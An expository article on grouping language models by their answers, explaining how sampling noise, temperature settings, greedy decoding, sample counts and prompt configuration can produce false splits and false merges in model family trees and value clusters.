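# False groupings of language models caused by decoding noise and prompt format

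## How language models are grouped by their answers

A large language model is a program that continues text by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Thousands of these models exist, and their developers often publish little about the data and methods behind them. Many of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers, so outsiders can send in text and read the reply but cannot inspect the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers who want to know how models relate to one another therefore ask every model the same questions, measure how much the answers differ, and group the models whose answers are similar.

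Grouping language models by their answers is informative only to the extent that differences in the answers come from the models themselves. Answers also vary with the prompt's format and by chance, because a model normally samples its tokens at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Either source of variation can put one model in two groups or two unrelated models in the same group.

### From questions to a tree

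An *item* is one question or choice that every model must answer. An item may have several *wordings* that are meant to be equivalent. Each answer a model gives to one wording of an item is a *sample*. A model's *profile* is its answers across all the items, or the frequencies of those answers, which researchers write as a row of numbers.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for a one-word example of each of 96 categories, such as a tree, a tool or a cheese, usually repeating each question eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, so that item barely distinguishes the models. Wording affected the answers to some items. The models said diamond 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone", while a smaller panel of 44 models said it 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone".

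In this invented example, four models answer each of three items ten times, and the table shows how often each model chose the first option.

| Model | Tea (or coffee) | City (or countryside) | Tell a friend a painful truth (or keep quiet) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Dividing by ten gives model A the profile (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) and model B the profile (0.8, 0.3, 0.7). A simple *between-model distance* is the average gap per item. For A and B it is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. For A and C it is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.47. Doing this for every pair fills a distance matrix:

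| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.07 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0 |

Published studies differ mainly in what they put in the profile and how they compute the gap. *Deep Value Benchmark* uses the percentage of questions on which two models agree. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare answer frequencies, which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for answers with no overlap. Free-form replies need an extra step because two paragraphs rarely match exactly. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, describe the usual method. A second model turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the researcher averages the lists for repeated replies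 to the same question. The distance between two models is then the straight-line distance between their averages, scaled by the number of questions.

One of several methods then turns the matrix into a diagram. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. *Average linkage* defines the distance between two groups as the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each group. In the invented example, A and B merge at a distance of 0.07, C and D at 0.17, and the two pairs at 0.42, so a cut anywhere between 0.17 and 0.42 leaves two clusters.

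*Neighbour-joining*, which comes from genetics, also builds a tree pair by pair, but it joins models that are close to each other relative to their distances from all the rest. Each branch has its own length, so one model can be much further from the fork than its neighbour. The tree has no root. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that every tested model ends up at the tip of a branch, even if it is the parent of another, so the tree cannot show which models descend from which.

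*Multidimensional scaling* instead places each model as a point on a plane so that the distances between points match those in the matrix as closely as two dimensions allow. The axes have no meaning of their own, and some distances are distorted, as on a flat map of the Earth.

All of these methods will turn any matrix into a tidy picture, including a matrix of random numbers.

### Ancestry, values and convergence

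Researchers have drawn three kinds of conclusion from such pictures, most often about ancestry. Developers often make a model by training an existing one further, or by training a new one on another model's output (*distillation*), and models related in either way tend to give similar answers. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) and *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) both infer ancestry from neighbour-joining trees.

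Bruckner tested whether grouping models by their answers recovers documented families, using one-word answers from 165 models. For 59.5% of the models with a relative in the set, the nearest model belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. But when Bruckner cut the average-linkage tree into 19 clusters, one for each family label, the clusters barely matched the families. They scored 0.023 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because one label was a catch-all for 17 unrelated models. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. In these data, a model's nearest neighbour is therefore real evidence of kinship, but the large branches of the tree provide little, and heavy further training can erase the evidence.

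Claims about distillation are harder to check, since the developer may never disclose the training data. A blog post, *using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025), describes a tree that the developer Sam Paech built from models' characteristic words and phrases. The post infers from the tree that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Google's for its synthetic training text, though this is a guess based on writing habits. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested their method on twelve public models descended from two that were known to be distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The method correctly identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve. They warn that a candidate teacher can look close to a student merely because its prose resembles that of models in general, and their method corrects for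 this.

Other researchers interpret the groups as sets of models that share values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted numerical utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses thousands of such choices to show how each model ranks people, companies and countries. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with five types of human respondents to the World Values Survey, identified by hierarchical clustering.

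Models from the same company seem to give similar answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same provider mostly favour the same values, though the pattern is less clear for business effectiveness and social equity. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same developer agreed on 76.84% of questions and models from different developers on 72.2%. The gap is statistically significant but under five percentage points, so a modest effect of the question format could be just as large. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found differences between models from different regions and between one model's answers in different languages.

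The last kind of conclusion is that models are growing more alike. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) found that distances between 32 models from six families shrank with release date. Parikh's one-word answers give a more mixed result. Within the lineages of six major providers, newer models gave more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27 with release order), but the trend weakened to −0.12, indistinguishable from zero, when small models were compared only with small ones and flagships with flagships. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had moved toward the common answers, while several of Claude's generation-5 releases had moved away from them. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Parikh's questions, such as naming a cheese, have no correct answers, but most of the benchmarks Qiao and colleagues used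 do, and models that get more answers right will also agree more often.

### What the questions actually reach

A language model's answers depend on more than its weights. A *chat template* adds role markers and special tokens that mark where a user's message begins and ends. The operator may add a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Decoding settings determine how the program picks each token; one of them, *temperature*, controls how random the choice is. The weights, chat template, decoding settings and any system prompt make up a *configuration*, and a profile belongs to the configuration rather than to the weights alone.

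Parikh's data show that the way a model is run can affect its answers. In the study, 25 models could write out hidden reasoning before answering and let the user turn this off. With reasoning off, 22 of them gave less conventional answers. A study that ran one model with reasoning and a sibling model without it would therefore measure the effect of reasoning as well as the difference between the models. Parikh also compared Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, run on a local machine in a compressed 8-bit form, with the same model on a commercial service. The two had the same favourite answer in only 58 of the 96 categories, though both would carry the same name on a tree. The set-ups differed in more than one way, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compression.

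### False splits and false merges

A *false split* occurs when one model appears to be two or more because of noisy measurement or a difference in settings. Similarly, someone who fills in an anonymous questionnaire twice, once half asleep and once wide awake, can look like two people to whoever reads the forms.

Bruckner's measurements contain some likely cases of false grouping. The median distance between two halves of one model's samples was 0.140, a rough estimate of the *noise floor*, the distance to expect between two measurements of the same thing. The median between different models was 0.463. The median for one model on two different hosting services was 0.227, and in ten of 34 such pairs the two copies were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. A clustering program could easily put those copies in different groups. Some of these separations may be genuine,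 since a host can serve compressed or updated weights under the old name.

Conversely, a *false merge* occurs when unrelated models appear as one group because a setting or a shared habit of answering hides their differences. Similarly, two strangers who tick the middle box on every survey question just to finish will give matching answers even if their opinions differ.

Evasive answers can also group unrelated language models together. *REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models in Russian what they thought of 500 people, places and events from the post-Soviet region. Other models scored the replies for how positive and emotionally intense they were, and for how powerful they made the subject seem. Models that deflected with stock phrases clustered together regardless of country or developer. YandexGPT gave such generic replies 55% of the time, and GLM-4.7 about 1%.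 The rate of generic replies was one of the four measures used for clustering, so the method itself produced part of this result. But the evasive cluster was still calmer in tone than the most expressive one after generic replies were removed, so it does reflect a real style of answering. It becomes a false merge when someone takes it as evidence that the models share an origin or the same opinions of the subjects.

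### Random error and systematic shifts

Taking more samples reduces some of these mistakes but not others. Suppose model A in the invented table would choose tea 90% of the time in the long run. In ten samples, it will usually choose tea seven to ten times, and the typical error in the frequency is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 0.095. With a thousand samples, the error falls to about 0.0095. This *random error* increases the measured distance between profiles of the same model, because a distance cannot be negative and any chance mismatch adds to it. Profiles built from few samples therefore make false splits more likely.

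Acharyya and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a whole set of models. They draw their map from a centred matrix of squared distances. With *n* models, *m* items and *r* samples per item, the error in that matrix is, with high probability, at most K·n/√(m·r) + Γ/r, where Γ is an upper limit on how much any model's answers to one item vary and K is a constant that depends partly on Γ. Taking four times as many samples per item halves the first term and quarters the second. The proof assumes that all samples for an item come independently from one fixed distribution of answers. A new system prompt or template changes that distribution, so taking more samples then brings the average closer to a different value.

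A *systematic shift* changes a model's long-run answer frequencies. For example, if a coffee chain runs model A behind a system prompt about its city-centre shops, the model's frequencies might become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its distance would then be 0.33 from the original A and 0.10 from D, so average linkage would join it to D first. Taking ten thousand samples would only make that placement more certain.

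Some systematic shifts do less harm. If a setting moves every model's frequencies by the same amount, the gaps between models don't change. If it drives every model to the same answer, the gaps vanish and all the models merge into one group. A shift caused by one peculiar wording can also shrink if the researcher averages over many different wordings, but not if they repeat the same one.

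## Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature can systematically shift every answer a model gives. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. The program running the model divides each score by the temperature T and applies the *softmax* formula, which gives a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Lowering the temperature widens the differences between the divided scores and makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while raising it shifts probability toward the other tokens.

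Suppose an item has two one-token answers, such as tea and coffee, and all other tokens are too unlikely to matter. If the score for tea exceeds the score for coffee by g, the probability of tea at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)).

| Score difference g | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

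A model with g = 0.8 chooses tea 83% of the time at T = 0.5 and 63% of the time at T = 1.5. If all its items were like this one, its two profiles would be 0.20 apart, further than models C and D in the previous section's invented example (0.17), which would be a false split. A different model with g = 0.4 chooses tea 69% of the time at T = 0.5, as often as the first model does at T = 1, so the two would look identical, which would be a false merge. More samples would not correct either mistake.

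From the answers alone, an analyst can recover only the ratio g/T, which equals the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of tea. Multiplying by T, if it is known, gives g. This correction works for one-token answers, but in a longer reply temperature affects every token, and each token affects those after it.

In longer outputs, researchers have to measure the effect of temperature. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) measured it for travel destinations at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, in six settings (three airports, each with two personas). As the temperature rose, the destinations became more varied in all six settings, and the five most common made up a smaller share.

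### What greedy decoding discards

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it seems to avoid decoding noise. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) used it to compare the values that 24 language models endorse in the abstract with the values behind their choices in concrete dilemmas. The study set the temperature to 0 and *top_p* to 0.01. Top_p restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to the chosen figure, and at 0.01 that is almost always a single token. The paper says that with these settings the rankings barely change between identical runs, and so show "genuine model propensities" instead of random variation from decoding, but it reports no repeat runs to check this.

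The stability is plausible, because each abstract ranking draws on 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings and each dilemma-based ranking draws on 3,000 dilemmas, so a few changed answers would hardly matter. But a stable ranking can still misrepresent a model's propensities, because greedy decoding records only the most probable option. It makes a model that would choose tea with probability 0.51 look identical to one at 0.99 and opposite to one at 0.49.

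In the invented example, if the frequencies in the table were the true probabilities, greedy decoding would turn the profiles of A and B into (1, 0, 1) and those of C and D into (0, 1, 1). The two pairs would remain, but the differences within each pair would disappear. If C's probability of choosing the city were 0.49 instead of 0.6, its true profile would still be much closer to D (0.20) than to A (0.43), but its greedy profile would be (0, 0, 1), at a distance of 0.33 from both.

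Greedy decoding is still reasonable for a benchmark that averages right and wrong answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses temperature 0 for its translation task because this greatly reduces variance. Answers then change only on the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. It also advises against ranking models on grammar scores less than 0.05 apart, a margin wider than the remaining variation. Greedy decoding is less suitable for grouping models by their opinions, because the analyst also wants to know how strong each preference is, and greedy decoding discards that information on every item.

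### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Even the most probable option can change between runs. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. At temperature 0, the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. At 0.7, it was 0.99 for both. If every reply were identical, the score would be 0.03 to 0.05, because there would be one distinct reply in 30 or 20 runs. The results at temperature 0 correspond to roughly five to seven distinct replies from GPT-4o mini and two or three from Llama. The measure counts any change of wording, even if the meaning stays the same.

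Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a larger test. The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later. Such differences can build up far less in a one-word answer to a questionnaire than in an essay.

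The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. A model's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Batch size doesn't obviously explain Nicholson's Llama result, since that model handled one request at a time.

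*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers from greedy decoding differed across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. It traces one example to rounding errors that swapped the ranking of the two most likely tokens, and recommends 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the usual 16-bit kind but needs more memory.

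In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much rounding changes the probabilities themselves. They ran ten exam questions 50 times in batches with other questions, using four models on four types of processor. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, but the softmax formula that turns them into probabilities flattens out near 0 and 1.

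Rounding therefore distorts a greedy profile most when two answers are nearly tied. If tea has a probability of 0.51 and coffee 0.49, their scores differ by 0.04. If rounding lowers that difference by 0.05, the probability of tea at temperature 1 falls to just under 0.50, a change too small to notice in a sample of ordinary size. At temperature 0, the same rounding changes the recorded answer from tea to coffee.

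Providers can also change what they run without telling users. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. It also cites an evaluation of companies hosting the Kimi K2 model, where some hosts' tool use matched the reference version's by only 61–72%. Greedy decoding doesn't protect against such changes, but it can help detect them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An analyst can send greedy queries to a host and compare the tokens with those from a trusted copy.

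### Providers that fix or ignore the temperature

Analysts cannot set the temperature on many current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit temperature for both models, whose reasoning is always on. On Claude Opus 5, any value other than the default produces an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

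Some services ignore the temperature in a request without returning an error, so the analyst's records show a temperature that the model never used. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports from Google's migration guide that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore the setting.

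These rules tie decoding settings to model families. Suppose an analyst requests temperature 0 from every model, and two models have the same score difference of 0.8 on every item. An open-weight model on the analyst's own machine runs at temperature 0 and chooses the first option every time. A commercial model runs at temperature 1 despite the request and chooses it 69% of the time. Their choice rates differ by 0.31, although their preferences are identical. If the company runs all its models at temperature 1, they will tend to form their own branch, which looks like evidence of shared ancestry or values. The analyst cannot separate the effect of the company from the effect of temperature, because none of the company's models ran at another temperature.

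Turning reasoning off to gain control of the temperature creates another difference, since Parikh found that this made most models' answers less conventional.

To check whether the temperature setting is being ignored, an analyst can pick an item that a model answers one way about 70% of the time by default, then repeat it 20 times while requesting temperature 0. If the setting had no effect, the chance of 20 identical answers would be less than one in a thousand.

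### Choosing a setting

The simplest policy is to run every model at the same temperature, which removes one known difference between configurations. When some of the models are commercial, the most practical value is 1.0. OpenRouter's *Parameters* lists 1.0 as the default, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* recommends it as a starting point. But a company that hides the setting may not be using 1.0, so the temperatures may not match.

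Provider default settings suit a study of what ordinary users see. They are also the only option for many reasoning models, and they avoid settings that the developer never intended. For example, Google Cloud warns that lowering Gemini 3's temperature below 1.0 may cause looping. But defaults can differ between companies, so a branch of one company's models may partly reflect that company's default settings.

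Token probabilities are the best choice for short answers from open-weight models. One request can show that "tea" has a probability of 0.69, which would take hundreds of samples to estimate closely, and the analyst can recalculate the figure for any temperature. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could also show which answers rounding is likely to change. Many commercial reasoning models don't provide token probabilities, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the request for them along with the temperature setting. Even when a reasoning model does provide them, the probability of its final word applies only to the reasoning it has just written, and different reasoning might have led to a different answer.

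Running each model at several temperatures takes more compute but tests whether the grouping depends on the temperature chosen. For one-token answers, the analyst can also calculate g at each temperature and check that it stays the same. If it does, temperature affects the answers as the formula describes, and models run at different temperatures can be put on a common scale. If models change groups between 0.7 and 1.0, the analyst has no good reason to interpret either grouping as evidence of ancestry or shared values.

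## The number of samples per item

After choosing decoding settings, an analyst has to decide how many times to ask each model each question. Qiao and colleagues took one response per prompt, and Parikh usually took eight. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) took ten for each of 30 questions under each of 100 personas, or 30,000 requests per model. Cost rises in proportion to the number of samples, so taking fewer samples per question leaves money for more questions.

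Taking too few samples lengthens some models' distances much more than others', which can change who appears to be related to whom.

### Deriving the noise floor

On an item with several possible answers, one model gives answer *k* with probability p_k, and another gives it with probability q_k. The analyst draws *n* samples from each model and records how often each answer appears. The squared distance between the models is the sum over all answers of the squared difference between the two recorded frequencies. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing companies that serve language models, compares models' tool choices in essentially this way.

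Each recorded frequency equals the true probability plus a random error. The error averages zero, and its variance is p_k(1 − p_k)/n for the first model and q_k(1 − q_k)/n for the second. When the analyst squares the gap between two frequencies, positive and negative errors no longer cancel, so both variances add to the expected result. For one answer it is

(p_k − q_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/n + q_k(1 − q_k)/n.

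The probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, so summing p_k(1 − p_k) over the answers gives 1 − Σp², where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities. The whole item therefore gives

**expected squared distance = true squared distance + (1 − Σp²)/n + (1 − Σq²)/n.**

*Sample What You Say* (2026) calls Σp² the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same outcome. So 1 − Σp² is the chance that two samples from the same model disagree. If the analyst measures one model twice, with n samples each time, the true distance is zero but the expected squared distance is 2(1 − Σp²)/n, which is the noise floor for that item. The floor is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and 1.8/n for one that chooses evenly among ten answers.

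Suppose an item has two options, and a model chooses the first with probability 0.7. Then Σp² is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so two of its samples disagree 42% of the time. With five samples per run, the expected squared distance between two runs is 2 × 0.42/5, or 0.168.

Two different models might choose the first option with probabilities 0.95 and 0.80. The gap is 0.15 on each option, so the true squared distance is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. The chance that two samples from the same model differ is 0.095 for the first model and 0.32 for the second. With five samples per item, sampling noise therefore adds (0.095 + 0.32)/5 = 0.083 to the expected squared distance, bringing it to 0.128. This is smaller than the expected squared distance for the one model measured twice, so the two different models look more alike.

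| Samples per run | One model measured twice (0.70 and 0.70) | Two different models (0.95 and 0.80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 30 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.045 |

The order becomes correct at ten samples, when the different models are slightly farther apart than the repeated model is from itself. At 30 samples they are about twice as far apart. Even then, more sampling would remove most of the repeated model's apparent distance from itself, but less than half of the distance between the different models.

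These are averages, and the result on any single item varies a lot. If every item were like this one and the analyst took five samples of each, adding items would make the error more likely. With ten items, the repeated model would look further from itself than the two different models look from each other about two times in three. With 100 items that would happen about nine times in ten, and with 1,000 it would be almost certain. More items bring the average squared distance closer to its expected value, which at five samples is larger for the repeated model than for the two different models.

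Distances based on absolute differences also have a noise floor, which falls more slowly than that of squared distances, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In the invented tea-and-coffee example, model A had frequencies of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 from ten samples per item. If those were its true probabilities, two new runs of ten samples per item would on average be about 0.13 apart. The measured distance between A and B, the closest pair, was only 0.07. A and B could therefore be the same model under two names or two somewhat different models, and ten samples on each of three items are too few to tell which.

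The formula also assumes that both runs draw from exactly the same distribution of answers, which may not be true in practice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the measured distance between instances of the same model can be quite large even on a reputable service such as Together.ai, and attributes this to differences in the software that runs the model. An analyst comparing copies on different hosts should therefore treat 2(1 − Σp²)/n as the minimum to expect.

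### Unequal noise floors

Using few samples would matter less if every model had the same noise floor, because every squared distance would rise by the same amount and the closest pair would still be closest on average. The order in the table is wrong because the model at 0.70 varies more than the models at 0.95 and 0.80.

Each model's noise term is added to its squared distance from every other model. With five samples, a model that chooses evenly among ten answers adds 0.9/5 = 0.18 to each of these distances, while a model that gives one of two answers 99% of the time adds 0.004. The model with more varied answers therefore looks isolated, and on a tree it tends to sit at the end of a long branch. A reader could easily mistake it for one with an independent origin or unusual values.

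Near-deterministic models that share the same most likely answers look like a tight group, partly because sampling adds so little noise to the distances between them. If their most likely answers differ, the models really are far apart, and a few samples per item are enough to show it.

Noise floors probably differ this much between real models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asked several models rephrased yes/no questions. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave almost entirely one answer, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 were closer to an even split. An even split gives a noise term of 0.5/n, about five times that of a 95-to-5 split. The comparison is imperfect because the answers varied with the wording as well as by chance. But if stronger models are generally more consistent, a study with few samples will tend to place them closer together for that reason alone,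 and readers may mistake this for a convergence of values.

Temperature also changes the noise floor. For the earlier model that prefers tea by a score difference of 0.8, the chance that two samples disagree rises from 0.28 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.47 at 1.5. Running two models at different temperatures therefore gives them different noise floors, in addition to shifting their answers.

### How PhyloLM measures relatedness

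PhyloLM, the method that Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri use to infer ancestry, takes its distance measure from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by choosing a set of genes and measuring how common each variant, or *allele*, is in each population. Populations that separated recently tend to have similar allele frequencies. PhyloLM treats a language model as a population, a short piece of text (a *context*) as a gene, and the token that the model writes next as an allele. Asking a model to continue the same context many times is like checking which allele of a gene many members of a population carry.

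Yax and colleagues took their contexts from a collection of mathematical web pages and a collection of programming problems. They cut each text at a random point between the 20th and 100th characters and let the model continue. They wanted contexts on which models differ moderately. "May the force be with" would be useless because every model continues it with "you", and so would a context that every model continues differently, because no two models would ever match.

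Models divide text into tokens differently, so one may write "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den". The researchers therefore compared the first four characters of each continuation, which are "Bide" in both cases. They sampled only at a temperature of 0.7.

The next step uses a formula from the geneticist Masatoshi Nei. Let P(a|g) be the frequency with which the first model continues context *g* with token *a*, and let Q(a|g) be the same for the second model. Their similarity is

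**S = ΣP(a|g)Q(a|g) / √(ΣP(a|g)² × ΣQ(a|g)²),**

where each sum covers all the contexts and all the tokens. The top of the fraction measures how often a sample from one model matches a sample from the other. The bottom measures how often each model would match itself. S is 1 if the two sets of frequencies are identical and 0 if they have no token in common. The distance is −log S, and neighbour-joining turns the distances into a tree.

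### Choosing 128 contexts and 32 samples

Yax and colleagues tested how many contexts and samples the method needs, trying 16 to 256 contexts and 8 to 128 samples per context. Testing all their models would have cost too much, so they used only the five smallest OpenAI models then available. For each combination they drew eight separate sets of contexts, computed the similarities from each set, and measured how much the eight results differed.

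The results became more stable as the number of contexts grew, while the number of samples made almost no difference. Taking very few samples would save money, but the results could be stable and still wrong, as Yax and colleagues recognised. Two models seldom produce the same token on a single try, so with very few samples all the models look different from one another, however many contexts the analyst uses. The table of similarities then approaches an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal, where the method compares each model's samples with themselves, and values near zero everywhere else.

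In a second test, the researchers built a reference table from 2,048 contexts with 128 samples each and checked how close smaller combinations came to it. This time the number of samples mattered a great deal. For any given number of samples, adding contexts helped up to a point, then made little difference. The researchers chose 128 contexts with 32 samples each as a reasonable compromise, and the programming contexts led them to the same choice. This takes 4,096 short requests per model, which they estimate uses about a tenth as many tokens as MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.

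The noise-floor formula explains both tests. Suppose an analyst measures one model twice, with separate samples each time. On average, the top of Nei's fraction is correct, because the two runs' errors are independent. The bottom is too large, because squaring a noisy frequency adds its variance, so each sum there comes out at Σp² + (1 − Σp²)/n per context instead of Σp². With many contexts, the model's similarity to itself is therefore about

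**Σp² / (Σp² + (1 − Σp²)/n).**

If Σp² averages 0.2 across the contexts, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.67, at eight samples. At 32 samples it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.025), or about 0.89. The correct value is 1 in both cases.

| Samples per context | Varied model (Σp² = 0.2) | Moderate model (Σp² = 0.5) | Near-deterministic model (Σp² = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
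| 32 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The formula does not include the number of contexts, which is why the first test could find results that were stable but too low. The formula also shows that some models lose more similarity than others. At eight samples, two different near-deterministic models with a true similarity of 0.9 would score about 0.89, while the varied model would score 0.67 against itself.

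Even at 32 samples, PhyloLM makes models with varied answers look more distant than they are. Yax and colleagues estimated from the same five small models that their similarities varied by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they treated any difference visible in their charts as real. They noted that the noise may change from one model to another, but repeating the estimate for every model would have cost too much. The estimate measures how much the results vary between sets of contexts, so it leaves out the error that shifts every set in the same direction. Using 32 samples is a sensible starting point for similar models, but newer models may need more or fewer depending on how varied their answers are.

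### The Mistral family tree

PhyloLM can still recover real ancestry. Yax and colleagues tested it on models descended from Mistral 7B, whose developers had disclosed which model they started from. The family tree contained nine models. Neighbour-joining cannot show one model as the ancestor of another, so the researchers set aside the four that were ancestors, and the method had to work out the branching from the other five.

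The five models fall into three groups: TenyxChat and MedChat3.5 come from OpenChat 3.5, NeuralHermes 2.5 and H4rmoniousAnthea come from OpenHermes 2.5, and DocsGPT comes from Zephyr Beta. The reconstructed tree matched the documented one exactly with the mathematical contexts, and had the correct branching but a misplaced root with the programming contexts. The plotting software had chosen that root because neighbour-joining does not produce one, and the researchers drew their later trees without a root.

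This is good evidence that the distances carry information about descent, but the test was small. Five models can form only 15 unrooted trees, so a random guess would be right one time in 15. The models also shared an ancestor and size, so their noise floors were probably similar. It is harder to recover a tree that mixes models from many companies, some with varied outputs and some nearly deterministic.

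### One response per prompt

Many studies of longer answers collect only one response per prompt from each model. The analyst represents each response as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, then measures the distance between two models' embeddings for each prompt and averages the distances over all prompts.

The result is the expected distance between two random responses, one from each model. This differs from the distance between the models' average responses, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose someone measures the distance between two cities by picking a random address in each. The answer will be about right for London and Paris, but for London and London it will be several miles instead of zero.

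Qiao and colleagues distinguish the expected distance between two models' single responses from the distance between their average responses. The two distances agree only if a model always gives the same response or its responses to a prompt barely vary. Otherwise, the paper proves, the first can exceed the second by as much as the sum of the two models' *spreads*. A model's spread is the typical distance between one of its responses and its average response to the same prompt.

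The expected squared distance between single responses from two models exactly equals the squared distance between the models' averages plus the variance of each model's responses. This is the noise-floor formula with n = 1. For two runs of the same model, the expected squared distance is therefore twice that model's variance. If the analyst averages the embeddings of *r* responses from each model before comparing them, each variance term is divided by *r*.

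Adding prompts doesn't shrink those terms. Each prompt contributes a true squared distance and noise, both positive, so the average over 10,000 prompts settles at the average true squared distance plus the average noise. Some studies divide the total by a different power of the number of prompts, which makes the noise look smaller as prompts are added. But this shrinks the true distances by the same factor, so the noise is just as large relative to them.

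A single-response distance is still useful for some purposes. Someone choosing between two chatbots may want to know how much their next replies are likely to differ, and random variation contributes to that difference. The distance can also rank pairs of models correctly if all the models vary to a similar degree. It is much weaker evidence about ancestry or values, because more varied responses alone can increase a model's distance from related models.

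### More items or more samples

One sample per question can be enough for an accurate benchmark score but too few for measuring the distance between two models. A benchmark score averages right and wrong answers, so over many questions lucky answers offset unlucky ones. In a distance, both count as mismatches, so the errors add up.

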